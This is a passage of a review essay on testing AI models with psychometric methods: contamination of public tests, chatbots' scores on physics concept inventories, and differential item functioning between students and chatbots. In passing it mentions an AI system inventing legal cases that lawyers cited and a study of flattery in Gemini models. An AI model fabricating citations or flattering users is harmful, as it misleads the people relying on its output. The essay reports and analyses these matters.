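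They also warn of false certification. Researchers reported how a language model did on the bar exam, and the result attracted wide media attention. A judge in Wyoming later sanctioned three lawyers for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. Inventing cases is a good example of an error like the pounds rule, because few human candidates would do it and the people who write a bar exam therefore have little reason to test for it. The lawyers may never have heard of the exam result, so the sanctions are not evidence that the score misled them.

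Developers who build tests specifically for AI need a population on which to calibrate the items, but it is unclear whether one model counts as an individual or, since its answers change with the prompt, as a population. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals, so it had far fewer than 4,500 independent test takers. New models also appear so quickly that any calibration may soon be out of date. Researchers have one advantage over psychologists because they can change a model's training or the order of the answer options and observe the effect on the same model.

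In 2019, *On the Measure of Intelligence* already recommended separate tests for AI, designed using the methods of psychological testing. It pointed out that developers can look at the tasks in a human intelligence test, solve them themselves and write the solution into a program.

Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, presents a working example. The test taker sees the start of a sequence and has to continue it. One sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, and the pattern is Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy. Difficulty does not depend on how many people or models get the item right. It comes from a small language model that serves as a reference:

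difficulty = the minimum over all patterns p of [−log₂ P(p | sequence) + log₂ T(p)]

A pattern counts only if it produces the right continuation. P is the probability that the reference model gives to a description of the pattern after seeing the sequence, and T is the number of tokens (pieces of text) the model needs to work out the continuation. If P is 1 in 2²⁰ for the best description and T is 256, the difficulty is 20 + 8 = 28 bits. Each additional bit doubles the estimated search needed to find the answer. In practice, another language model looks for short descriptions and may miss the best one, so the calculated difficulty is an upper bound. A program can generate new items at any time, and nobody has to solve an item before knowing roughly how hard it is.

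Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve models. They did worse on items with a higher calculated difficulty (a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and performance), and their results correlated at 0.76 with an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. With only twelve models, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Calculating difficulty removes the need to calibrate items on people, and using fresh items makes memorised answers much less likely to affect the results. But the test measures how well a system finds patterns in sequences, so it could not certify that a model understands force or can do legal research. A test designed for AI needs validity evidence for its intended use just as much as a test designed for people.

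Defenders of benchmarks reply that a test can be useful without measuring a trait. Sühr and colleagues agree that benchmarks have driven progress by ranking models. When other researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of labelled images, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking stayed much the same. This is a good defence of leaderboards but not of certification, because the best of ten models may still be unsafe to use.

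Another reply is that a competent system need not work like a person. A pocket calculator adds in a way no child does, and people still trust its answers. The keystone argument is compatible with this view, because its definition of understanding depends only on which strings a system labels correctly, not on how it labels them. Freiesleben starts from human theories mainly because people will hear a word like "reasoning" in its human sense, but accepts that the right network for language models may be different.

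Some requirements might still apply to any competent system. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) argues that a model which gets 3 × 3 right but 3 + 3 wrong has probably memorised the first answer or matched a surface pattern. This is convincing for arithmetic, where multiplication is repeated addition, but less so when a prerequisite only reflects the order in which schools teach a subject, since a model may have learned the topics in a different order.

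The two sides disagree less once the claim is specific. Someone who says that a model has the same understanding of force as a student with the same score needs evidence of measurement invariance. Someone who says only that the model can check the loads on a bridge doesn't need that evidence, but does need to show that the model's test scores predict how well it checks loads. Freiesleben makes the same demand of anyone who chooses a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score. A trial on real forms would be better evidence than the score, but it would still miss errors that depend on some rare detail, as the pounds rule does. To find those errors, researchers have to study how the model reaches its answers, including the correct ones.

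## AI systems taking physics concept inventories

Physics teachers began giving concept inventories to chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave the FCI to the 9 January 2023 version of ChatGPT. That version could read only text, so Kortemeyer described the diagrams in words, as teachers do for blind students. ChatGPT scored 18 out of 30.

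ChatGPT made several mistakes that students also make. For example, it answered that an object moves in the direction of a new force, regardless of its earlier motion. Item 19 is a question about whether two moving blocks ever have the same speed. ChatGPT answered that they never do, even though in its own figures one block sped up from 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second while the other stayed at 2.

*AI and the FCI* (West, 2023) tested ChatGPT3.5 on a modified version of the Force Concept Inventory. By some measures, the model did as well as or better than the median student after a semester of physics, though its results were uneven. Later that year, Kieser and colleagues reported a score above 80% for GPT-4.

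### Tests with pictures

ChatGPT did much worse when it had to read graphs. After it gained the ability to process images in October 2023, *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (Polverini and Gregorcic, 2023) tested it on screenshots of the 26 TUG-K items, submitting each item 60 times because a chatbot chooses its words partly at random and may answer differently each time. ChatGPT averaged 42%, compared with 47% for the 471 students who had taken the revised test.

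They then read half of the responses and judged separately whether each one described the graph correctly and whether its physics was correct. The physics was correct in 70% of the responses, but the graph description was correct in only 31%. Of the 327 correct answers, 48% came with both a correct description and correct physics. The other 52% came with at least one error or omission, though some of these were harmless.

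In item 4, students must find how far a lift travels in three seconds, which is the area under part of a graph. ChatGPT chose the right method every time but reached the right answer in only 10% of the runs. When Polverini and Gregorcic replaced the graph with a description in words, it was right in all 60 runs. The description gave the coordinates of the main points, so ChatGPT no longer had to do the hard part of reading the graph. The trial was meant to remove that step, and the result is good evidence that ChatGPT could do the remaining physics on this item.

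Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025). They gave GPT-4o 54 inventories from PhysPort, in 35 languages altogether, and ran each item three times. It answered 81% of text-only items correctly and 79% of items with a picture it did not need, but only 49% of items that required the picture. FCI scores ranged from 20% in Punjabi, which is what guessing would give, to 74% in Polish and Portuguese. The physics is the same in every language, so part of the score must depend on how well the model reads the language.

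GPT-4o averaged 71% in English and beat the published student average in 69% of the comparisons across all languages. Beating the student average is less impressive than it sounds, because inventory developers aim for items that about half of students get right, so a model can do it by scoring a little over 50%.

Newer models improved quickly on graphs. In *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, Polverini and Gregorcic (2025) compared models from three companies on four inventories made up almost entirely of picture items. In *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education*, Kortemeyer (2025) gave GPT-5 Thinking the whole TUG-K in one file. The model missed only two items, both of which require identifying the graph that shows the integral of another graph.

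| Test taker | Runs | TUG-K score |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4, late 2023 | 60 | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 50% |
| o3 | 10 | 88.5% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1 | 92% |
| 471 students | | 47% |

Progress was slower on some other tests. On an inventory about lenses and mirrors, the best model in the 2025 comparison scored 52%.

### Why public items leave the question open

All of these tests are public, so a language model may have seen their items during training, a problem that researchers call contamination. Suppose that a model answers a share m of the items from memory and can work out a share u of the others. Its score is

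score = m + (1 − m)u

A model that has memorized none of the items but can solve 90% of them would score 90% (m = 0, u = 0.9). So would a model that has memorized 80% of the items and can solve only half of the rest (m = 0.8, u = 0.5), but it would score 50% on new items.

In 2023, Kortemeyer suspected that the FCI was in ChatGPT's training data. To check, he changed the story and the order of the options in the last question. ChatGPT's answer stayed the same in substance, so it had not simply memorised a letter. But he tested only one of the 30 items this way, and a model trained on several explanations of an item could adapt them to a new story.

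Kortemeyer and colleagues give two reasons why contamination may be limited. Scientific papers usually keep the answer key apart from the questions, and training data are less likely to include obscure inventories. The first reason does not account for web pages that print a question with its explanation. The second is fair but does not apply to the FCI.

Wrong answers are better evidence about whether a model has memorised a test. ChatGPT-4 read the text in the TUG-K screenshots without trouble, so if it had memorised the answer to item 4, it could have given that answer without reading the graph. Its failures on that item suggest that it hadn't. This argument only works for wrong answers, so it can't show whether GPT-5 Thinking had memorised the answers to the 24 items it got right.

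Researchers can also test a model's memory directly. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) does this for psychological questionnaires. The researchers give a model only the name of a questionnaire and an item number, ask for the item's text, and compare the response with the original. The same method would work for the FCI. Reproducing an item would show that the model had memorised it, but failing to do so would prove little, because a model might recognise a question it cannot recite.

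### A test the models had not seen

The simplest solution is to use new items. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, could do this because three of them had helped to write the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory (CRCI). Its 21 items test understanding of how motion looks from different moving viewpoints at everyday speeds. The developers interviewed students, consulted experts and ran pilots, and Zamboni, Marzari and colleagues (2026) published the statistical analysis in *A diagnostic multiple-choice questionnaire on student misconceptions about relativity in classical mechanics*. According to PhysPort's *Classical Relativity Concept Inventory (CRCI)*, the test's reliability is 0.78 out of a maximum of 1, and it has too few hard items to separate the best students. The shortage of hard items will also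 limit what the test can show about the best models.

Tufino and colleagues tested three models between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026. A conference abstract from the previous June, *An inventory on the principle of relativity and the principle of equivalence* (2025), had described an earlier version with 22 items, so the test was publicly known, but its questions and answer key had not appeared online. The physics was not new to the models, since textbooks cover it and contain similar problems.

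Each model received a screenshot of one item at a time, translated into English, and answered it 30 times. It had to describe the picture, reason step by step, and then choose an option. The comparison group was 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento.

Tufino and colleagues first ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning off and the two Gemini models with reasoning on. They wanted all three to have the same temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of a model's output, and OpenAI does not let users set it for GPT-5.2 while reasoning is on. They later ran GPT-5.2 again with reasoning on, at two levels.

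| Test taker | Average score | Items always right | Items right less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 85% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 86% | 11 | 2 |
| Students | 62% | 0 | 7 |

This is strong evidence that the models can do much of this physics without having seen the questions. It does not show how far contamination raised scores on the older tests, because the three models did not take an older test under the same conditions.

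The averages are imprecise, despite the 1,890 responses, because there are only 21 items. Repeating an item 30 times only shows how a model does on that item. GPT-5.2's accuracy without reasoning varied between items with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so the standard error of its average is 37/√21, or about 8 points. On another 21 items of the same kind, its score could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 89%.

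Two decisions about scoring also moved the averages. Item Q1 originally used the word "comoving" for something fixed to a body. GPT-5.2 interpreted the word in a special sense from relativity theory and was wrong in 97% of runs, while 87% of the students, who read the item in Italian, got it right. When "attached" replaced "comoving", GPT-5.2 was right in 80% of runs, and Tufino and colleagues report only this new result. The change is reasonable, but it added nearly four points to GPT-5.2's average. Item Q21 has two acceptable answers, C and E, and Gemini 3 Pro always chose E. In one supplementary table, only C counts as correct, which lowers the model's average from 89% to 84%.

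### A drone and a sliding container

In item Q4, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes below on a boat moving along the river at constant speed. A drone flies straight across to the opposite bank. The student has to compare the drone's speed relative to Alice with its speed relative to Roberto.

The two velocities are at right angles, so if the drone's speed is d and the boat's is b, the speed relative to Alice is √(d² + b²), which is always greater than d. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat at 3, Alice measures 5 metres per second. On this item, 84% of the students chose "greater".

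GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose option C in all 30 runs, which states that nobody can tell without knowing the speeds. According to Tufino and colleagues, it misread the picture every time and gave the drone some motion in the boat's direction. For an angle θ between the two velocities, the speed relative to Alice is

√(d² + b² − 2db cos θ)

This is greater than d only if b is greater than 2d cos θ. When θ is less than 90 degrees, the answer depends on the speeds, so option C is correct for the picture GPT-5.2 described.

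More reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.2 on Q4, raising its accuracy to 7% at the medium level and 13% at the high level. It did help on an item about a pendulum in free fall, where the mistake was in the physics and accuracy rose from 60% to 100%. Both results fit the diagnosis that GPT-5.2 failed Q4 because of the picture. A version of Q4 that described the picture in words, like the one for the lift item, would test this more directly.

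Item Q15 concerns water in a container that slides down a frictionless slope. Gravity accelerates the container and the water equally along the slope, so only the part of gravity perpendicular to the slope presses the water against the container. The surface therefore settles parallel to the slope. Only 21% of the students answered correctly, while Gemini 3 Flash was right in all 30 runs.

However, 23 of those 30 responses misdescribed the picture. The mistake concerned one of the wrong options, so it did not change the answer. These are hardly false positives in the sense used for the FCI, since nothing suggests that the model misunderstood the physics. But a perfect score on this item is poor evidence that the model can read such drawings, and the model might have rejected the correct option if it had misread that one instead.

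GPT-5.2 produced a clearer false positive on Q16, which adds friction to the same problem. Only one of its 30 answers was correct. In that answer, it argued that the water surface must be steeper than the slope, which is physically impossible, then misread the options and chose the correct one.

### Whether models choose the students' wrong answers

The table shows the 11 items that GPT-5.2, without reasoning, missed at least once. The percentages beside the wrong options are shares of all answers.

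| Item | GPT-5.2 correct | GPT-5.2's top wrong option | Students correct | Students' top wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 80% | B (20%) | 87% | B (13%) |
| Q2 | 77% | D (23%) | 78% | A (15%) |
| Q4 | 0% | C (100%) | 84% | B (9%) |
| Q6 | 87% | B (13%) | 40% | B (43%) |
| Q10 | 77% | A (17%) | 76% | A (12%) |
| Q13 | 97% | B (3%) | 75% | B (24%) |
| Q15 | 7% | E (93%) | 21% | A (30%) |
| Q16 | 3% | A (70%) | 39% | C (24%) |
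| Q17 | 60% | B (40%) | 31% | A (27%) |
| Q20 | 10% | B (47%) | 53% | A (42%) |
| Q21 | 43% | D (57%) | 81% | A (10%) |

GPT-5.2's most common wrong option matches the students' on four items: Q1, Q6, Q10 and Q13. Picking a wrong option at random would produce about three matches. GPT-5.2 also made only 18 mistakes in 120 runs on those four items. On the six items it missed most often, its most common wrong option never matched the students'.

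The two weaker models agreed with each other more. Gemini 3 Pro failed most of its runs on Q4, Q16 and Q20. On Q4 and Q20, its most frequent wrong answer was the same as GPT-5.2's, although on Q4 it chose the right answer just as often. Two items are weak evidence, but they suggest that models from different companies may share mistakes that a test developer could use as distractors.

Wheeler and Scherr reported in 2023 that ChatGPT's wrong answers often mirrored students' misconceptions, and some of the errors in Kortemeyer's FCI trial did too. Results may differ between studies because early models made mistakes in physics, while newer ones mostly misread pictures. Models asked to imitate students do not reliably reproduce students' errors either. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models imitated students of different abilities on mathematics items, and their most common wrong answer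 matched that of real students on only 31–47% of items, modestly above chance.

Tufino and colleagues also argue that models concentrate their answers on fewer options than students do. They measured this with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i. H is 0 when all answers go to one option and 2.3 when they are spread evenly over five. On Q17, GPT-5.2 split its answers 60–40 between two options, for an entropy of 0.97, while the students' entropy was at least 1.9. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compared each model with the students across the 21 items. The test ranks the differences in entropy by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other. All three models' answers were significantly more concentrated than the students' (p < 0.005).

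The test supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because the entropy calculation includes correct answers. A model that is always right therefore has an entropy of 0. Gemini 3 Flash was always right on 17 of the 21 items, so its result mostly reflects its higher score compared with the students.

Wrong answers alone are more informative. GPT-5.2 missed ten items more than once, and on seven of them it chose the same wrong option every time it missed. The students' wrong answers were usually more spread out, though on Q20, 89% of them went to one option, compared with about half of GPT-5.2's. Kortemeyer and colleagues found similar consistency in GPT-4o. When it got an item wrong three times, it gave the same wrong answer each time in 53% of cases, compared with the 6% expected from choosing randomly among the four wrong options.

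Thirty runs of one model are more like one student taking the test 30 times than like 30 students, and one student would probably repeat the same mistakes too. To find out whether models as a group make more uniform mistakes than people, researchers would have to compare many models with many students. Items like Q4, which GPT-5.2 always missed despite its higher total score, are good candidates to analyze for differential item functioning.

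### Later models

Tufino and colleagues classified what the models wrote, which may not reflect how the models arrived at their answers. They settled the coding rules using a sample of responses but do not report how often coders agreed. They also warn that a single inventory with many perspective drawings may exaggerate the share of visual errors.

On 9 March 2026, less than four months after releasing it, Google withdrew the version of Gemini 3 Pro used in the test. A repeat of the test with its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used a higher temperature and a lower reasoning level. Accuracy rose from 13% to 100% on Q20 but fell from 40% to 17% on Q4. A user who relied on the old model's errors to predict which items the new one would get wrong would have been misled.

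Nobody appears to have published results on this inventory for later models. The closest evidence comes from other tasks. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) reports that the newest of three generations of models scored higher and varied less on ordinary physics problems. In *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and GPT-6 Astra grade computer-generated answers to four exercises on motion graphs. One graph received full marks although its line was broken and branched. The researchers selected cases for close inspection, so the study gives no error rate, and grading a graph is a different task from answering a question about one.

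The relativity inventory will also be less useful for testing new models. PhysPort now lists it, and although only teachers can download the full test, the page shows a sample question. Tufino and colleagues printed Q4 with its solution, and they plan to publish the models' raw responses, which describe the picture in every item. If a future model answers Q4 correctly, it may be because the model can interpret the drawing or because its training data included the paper.

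## Statistical tests of whether items work the same way for people and AI

On the relativity inventory, GPT-5.2 outscored the students overall but failed the drone item every time. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) searched for items like this with a differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, treating chatbots as one group and people as the other. To the authors' knowledge, nobody had applied DIF analysis to chatbots before.

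### How the comparison worked

The researchers used two tests that both included some pictures. One was a 22-item chemistry test that 931 high-school students took while preparing for their final exams. The other was the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by over 4,800 people. The chatbots were older and newer versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o and GPT-5.2), Gemini (1.5 Pro and 3 Pro) and Claude (3.5 and 4.5 Sonnet). The researchers gave each chatbot the whole test as a PDF 20 times, in separate sessions, and asked for a list of final answers. They counted each run as one "artificial student" and sampled the data so that there were ten people for each run.

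For each item, they measured ability by the score on all the other items, and left out people in score ranges that no chatbot had reached. They then applied the logistic-regression method, adding two terms to a prediction based on ability alone: one for being a chatbot, and one for any change in that effect with ability. They flagged an item if the chatbot terms improved the prediction significantly (p < 0.05) and by a worthwhile amount. The second condition is there because a trivial difference can be significant in a large sample. They measured the amount with McFadden's R²:

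R² = 1 − ln L(model) / ln L(null)

L is the probability of the observed answers under a fitted model, and the null model has no predictors. The method flagged an item only if R² was at least 0.035 higher with both chatbot terms than with ability alone. It flagged ten items on each test. The researchers also ran the Mantel-Haenszel method, which flagged 17 chemistry items and 29 entrance-exam items.

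To see how many flags would appear by chance, the researchers made 50 placebo datasets for each test, replacing the chatbots with 60 randomly chosen people. Any flag in these datasets is a false alarm. The Mantel-Haenszel method raised a few false alarms on many items. Logistic regression raised none on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged items 5, 9 and 10 8 to 11 times each. All three discriminate very poorly, with item-total correlations of 0.11, 0.08 and 0.04. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression, but only for items with an item-total correlation of at least 0.20. That removes item 5 from the ten flagged chemistry items. The cutoff is common, but the evidence for using it here comes from three items on one test.

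### Opposite labels

The Mantel-Haenszel method also flagged all 20 items that logistic regression flagged, but its labels for which group had the advantage, chatbots or people, were the opposite of logistic regression's for every one. If the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would be opposite on all 20 items about once in a million times, so one method's labels are almost certainly reversed.

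The raw success rates show that logistic regression correctly identifies which group an item favours. They agree with it on all ten chemistry items it flagged, and contradict the Mantel-Haenszel labels on all 17. On chemistry item 6, for example, 91.8% of students and 47.9% of chatbot runs were correct, yet the Mantel-Haenszel results list the item as favouring chatbots. Adjusting for ability could hardly turn that 44-point deficit into an advantage, because the two groups had similar averages over the whole test, 76% for chatbots and 71% for students.

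Items 6 and 7 are probably mislabelled, but Zeinfeld and colleagues treat the contradiction as a real disagreement between the methods and cite the two items as cases where DIF analysis finds a chatbot advantage that raw averages hide. Such cases are possible in principle. The logistic-regression labels look sound, at least for the chemistry test. The entrance exam's labels are harder to check because no success rates for its individual items have been published.

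### What the flagged items have in common

Two chemistry experts examined the items that logistic regression had flagged. The table shows the eight items they discussed.

| Item | What it requires | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Knowing that table salt consists of ions, not atoms | 56% | 86% |
| 16 | Tracking a solution's concentration through several steps | 43% | 92% |
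| 17 | Applying conservation of mass to a whole system | 48% | 98% |
| 19 | Assigning oxidation states | 37% | 80% |
| 6 | Interpreting pictures of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| 7 | Interpreting pictures of particles in a solution | 97% | 67% |
| 14 | Calculating a mass from the volume of a gas | 83% | 46% |
| 15 | Seeing that equal conditions let gas volumes stand for moles | 78% | 36% |

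The experts concluded that chatbots are good at applying fixed rules and avoid traps based on students' misconceptions, but have trouble with pictures, subtle wording and long calculations. The point about pictures fits the results on motion graphs and the relativity inventory. The point about long calculations is less convincing, because item 16 also takes several steps and the chatbots did far better than the students on it. The request for final answers may also have kept the older chatbots from writing out their calculations, which could explain the results on items 14 and 15.

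The experts knew which group each item favoured before they explained why. They did not examine the unflagged items, where pictures and subtle wording might be just as common. The list of flagged items is also incomplete. Neither method flagged item 20, which all the chatbot runs and 55% of students answered correctly. The software may have skipped it because the odds ratio becomes zero or infinite when a group makes no mistakes.

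### Whether models choose the same wrong answers as students

Zeinfeld and colleagues note that the experts' finding about misconceptions conflicts with earlier work by Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* That study used 3,202 four-option questions from six subject areas, each answered by at least 50 students. It tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. When a model was shown all the options and chose a wrong letter, it chose the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. When the researchers instead scored the text of each option without showing the model the others, the figure fell to 39–44%.

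It would help to know how often students who answer incorrectly choose the most popular distractor. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk explain their method with an example question on which 30%, 20% and 15% of students choose the three distractors. Of the students who get it wrong, 46% (30/65) choose the most popular one. If real questions are similar, the models' mistakes match the most common student mistake about as often as a student's mistakes do.

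Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, reached a more negative conclusion. They tested 18 models on 1,053 questions about reading, American history and economics, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each option. Large models put nearly all the probability on one option, so the researchers spread the probabilities out to match the students' answers as closely as possible. They then compared the adjusted probabilities with a baseline that is given the correct answer and assigns the distractors equal probability. Only a few very large models beat the baseline significantly, and only on the easiest set of reading questions. The models' responses resembled each other much more than they resembled people's.

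These two studies differ more in their measures than in the sizes of their models, so model size is unlikely to explain why they conflict. Both covered the same range of sizes and included Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The measures can give different results for the same model. Suppose that 60% of students choose the correct option and 25%, 10% and 5% choose the distractors, while a model gives the same options 60%, 15%, 13% and 12%. The same distractor ranks first for the students and the model, so the first study would count a match if the model got the question wrong. In the second study, the model would score only slightly better than the baseline, which gives each distractor 13.3%.

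The choice of questions also matters. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk counted only questions a model got wrong, where it presumably gave at least one distractor a substantial probability. Säuberli and colleagues included questions a model could answer easily, where the small probabilities left for the distractors may mean very little. The studies also covered different subjects. Many distractors in mathematics and physics come from a specific mistake that a model could also make. This may be less true of history, but neither study tested that explanation.

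The chatbot study conflicts with these results less than it seems to, because it scored answers only as right or wrong and so cannot show which distractors the chatbots chose. A chatbot can avoid a common misconception most of the time and still, when it makes a mistake, choose the distractor that students choose most often. On the relativity inventory, though, GPT-5.2's wrong answers matched the students' most common ones only about as often as expected by chance, so chatbots do not always favour the same distractors as students.

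In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 42 models answer reading questions from Cambridge English exams. The popularity of distractors (wrong options) among the models had a correlation of 0.32 with their popularity among people. The correlation was only 0.09 for whether a distractor attracts mainly weak or strong test takers. A teacher could therefore use models to roughly judge which wrong options look plausible, but not to find out which students will choose them.

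### Twenty runs are not twenty test takers

A DIF analysis assumes that test takers answer independently of each other, but twenty runs of GPT-4o come from the same model with the same training. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls it pseudoreplication to analyse such responses as if they came from separate participants. If researchers average 20 runs of each model to compare models, Lin counts one observation per model rather than 20.

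A standard formula shows how much information the repeated runs add:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per model, and ρ measures how similar runs of the same model are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. With six chatbots and 20 runs each, n is 120. If ρ is 0.5, the 120 runs are equivalent to about 11 independent test takers, and if ρ is 1, to six. Even weak similarity can greatly reduce the effective sample when each group of related responses is large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, analysed 8,830 responses to the same 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a ρ of only 0.17, which still reduced the effective sample to about 1,716.

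The placebo test of Zeinfeld and colleagues cannot detect this problem, because the 60 people who replaced the chatbots were all different people. A stricter placebo would pick six students and copy each one's answers 20 times. Suppose 60% of students at some ability level can answer an item. Among 120 different students at that level, the share of correct answers would usually be between 51% and 69%. With six students copied 20 times, it could easily be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and the analysis would flag many items that work the same way for everyone. The chatbots' runs vary a little, so the real problem is smaller, but the published p-values are still too low.

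Pooling the chatbots also hides differences between them. The observed 48% on item 6 could come from three chatbots that nearly always answered correctly and three that nearly always failed. The chatbots' scores form two clusters, one of older versions and one of newer, so item 6 might have been difficult only for chatbots from 2024.

Researchers could use many more models, but different models are not fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they come from the same developer or are both accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. As a result, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single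 model was right on 91%.

Asking one model to play different students does not create a population. Chen and colleagues told each model to answer as a weak, average or strong student, and accuracy in the strong and weak roles differed by about half a percentage point on average.

### Whether people and chatbots share an ability scale

To compare people and chatbots "of equal ability", a DIF analysis needs one scale on which a given score means the same thing for both. Strugatski and Alexandron (2025), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, had already found signs that it does not. They gave the same chemistry test and a 20-item section of the entrance exam to the three older chatbots. For each test taker, they counted the pairs of items in which the test taker failed the item that was easier for people but passed the harder one. This number,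 G, can be divided by its largest possible value:

G* = G / (r(J − r))

where r is the number of correct answers and J the number of items. G* is 0 if someone passes exactly the r easiest items and 1 if they pass exactly the r hardest. All three chatbots had significantly higher values than people on both tests, and they also differed from each other. These tests, too, counted each run as a separate test taker.

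The chemistry results support the same conclusion. Across the 22 items, the published success rates of students and chatbots have a correlation of −0.07. With so few items, the correlation for similar items could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4, but there is no sign that items that are hard for students are also hard for chatbots. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) uses a correlation like this one, between the item difficulties estimated for two groups, to measure how similarly a test works for them. In its simulations, the correlation fell as the number of items with DIF rose.

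Without a common scale, the direction of DIF is hard to interpret. Among test takers with the same total score k, one group's advantages on some items must cancel out its disadvantages on others:

Σⱼ [P(item j correct | k, chatbot) − P(item j correct | k, person)] = k − k = 0

where Σⱼ means adding up over all the items. Imagine a 22-item test with 16 text items and six picture items, all equally hard for people. A chatbot that answers all the text items and none of the picture items scores 16. The analysis matches it with people who also score 16 and who get about 73% of each kind right. All 22 items then show DIF, and the 16 text items favour the chatbot. If the researchers had matched by text items alone, the chatbot's equals would have been people with perfect scores on them, and only the picture items would have shown DIF. Zeinfeld and colleagues matched by the score on the other items,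 so the sum is only approximately zero in their case, but the same difficulty applies. They acknowledge that the tests may measure more than one ability.

The chatbots' advantage on items 16 and 17 is too large to dismiss in this way, because they beat the average student on those items by about 50 points even without matching. For smaller effects, we cannot tell from a DIF label alone whether chatbots are unusually good at an item or unusually bad at the rest of the test.

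### Which item parameters carry over

If the difficulty and discrimination values estimated from people's answers also held for AI systems, a certifier could use a model's score on a few items to predict its score on others. The table shows how closely these values agree with those estimated from models' answers.

| Property of the items | Test | Models | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
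| Success rate | 22 chemistry items | 6 chatbots, pooled | −0.07 |
| Difficulty | 20 algebra items | 6 models, one at a time | −0.01 to 0.83 |
| Discrimination | 793 reading items | 42 models | 0.23 |

The algebra figures come from *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (2024), for which Liu, Bhandari and Pardos ran each model 150 times. GPT-3.5's answers put the items in nearly the same order of difficulty as college students' answers did, with a correlation of 0.83, while Llama 2's showed no relation. But GPT-3.5's difficulties were typically off by 1.9 units on the ability scale. An error of that size can make a student's 50% chance of solving an item look like 13% or 87%. Difficulties estimated from fifty real students' answers were typically off by 0.55, although those students were also part of the group that supplied the correct values. The models' abilities varied much less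 than people's, with standard deviations of 0.29 to 0.58 compared with 0.98, as expected from repeated runs of one model.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found weaker agreement in a larger study, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* They asked more than 20 models to predict how hard medical, reading and college-admission questions are for people. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true difficulties. Difficulties calculated from the models' own answers agreed with the true ones even less.

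The discrimination figure from Chen and colleagues depended almost entirely on differences between models, because giving a single model four versions of the prompt produced an average correlation of about zero. An item that separates strong students from weak ones may therefore do little to separate strong models from weak ones.

Researchers can still hold the human values fixed and calculate where a model falls on the human scale. Song and Hong (2026) did this in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, where a model played 1,300 fictional Koreans in a survey about digital skills. They point out that the calculation does not assume that people and models share the construct. The model's answers were highly consistent (reliability of about 0.94) but did not resemble the population's. Among real people aged 60 or over with at most a primary education,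 86% gave the lowest possible answer to every question about computers, while none of the fictional people did.

A certifier can thus reuse the items and the answer key, and can truthfully report that a model scored as high as a student at some level. But the certifier needs separate evidence about the model to claim that it will pass the items such a student would pass, or to apply a pass mark set for students. For example, Hestenes and Halloun set the mastery mark for the Force Concept Inventory (FCI) at 85% based on how students with that score think.

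Item difficulties estimated from AI systems in one language also may not hold in another. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared models' answers to the same benchmark questions in English and other languages. On average, 48% of the items in a school mathematics benchmark and 32% of those in MMLU showed significant DIF relative to English. Someone certifying a model for use in Swahili would have to re-estimate the items' difficulty in Swahili.

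## Experiments that remove or change part of an item

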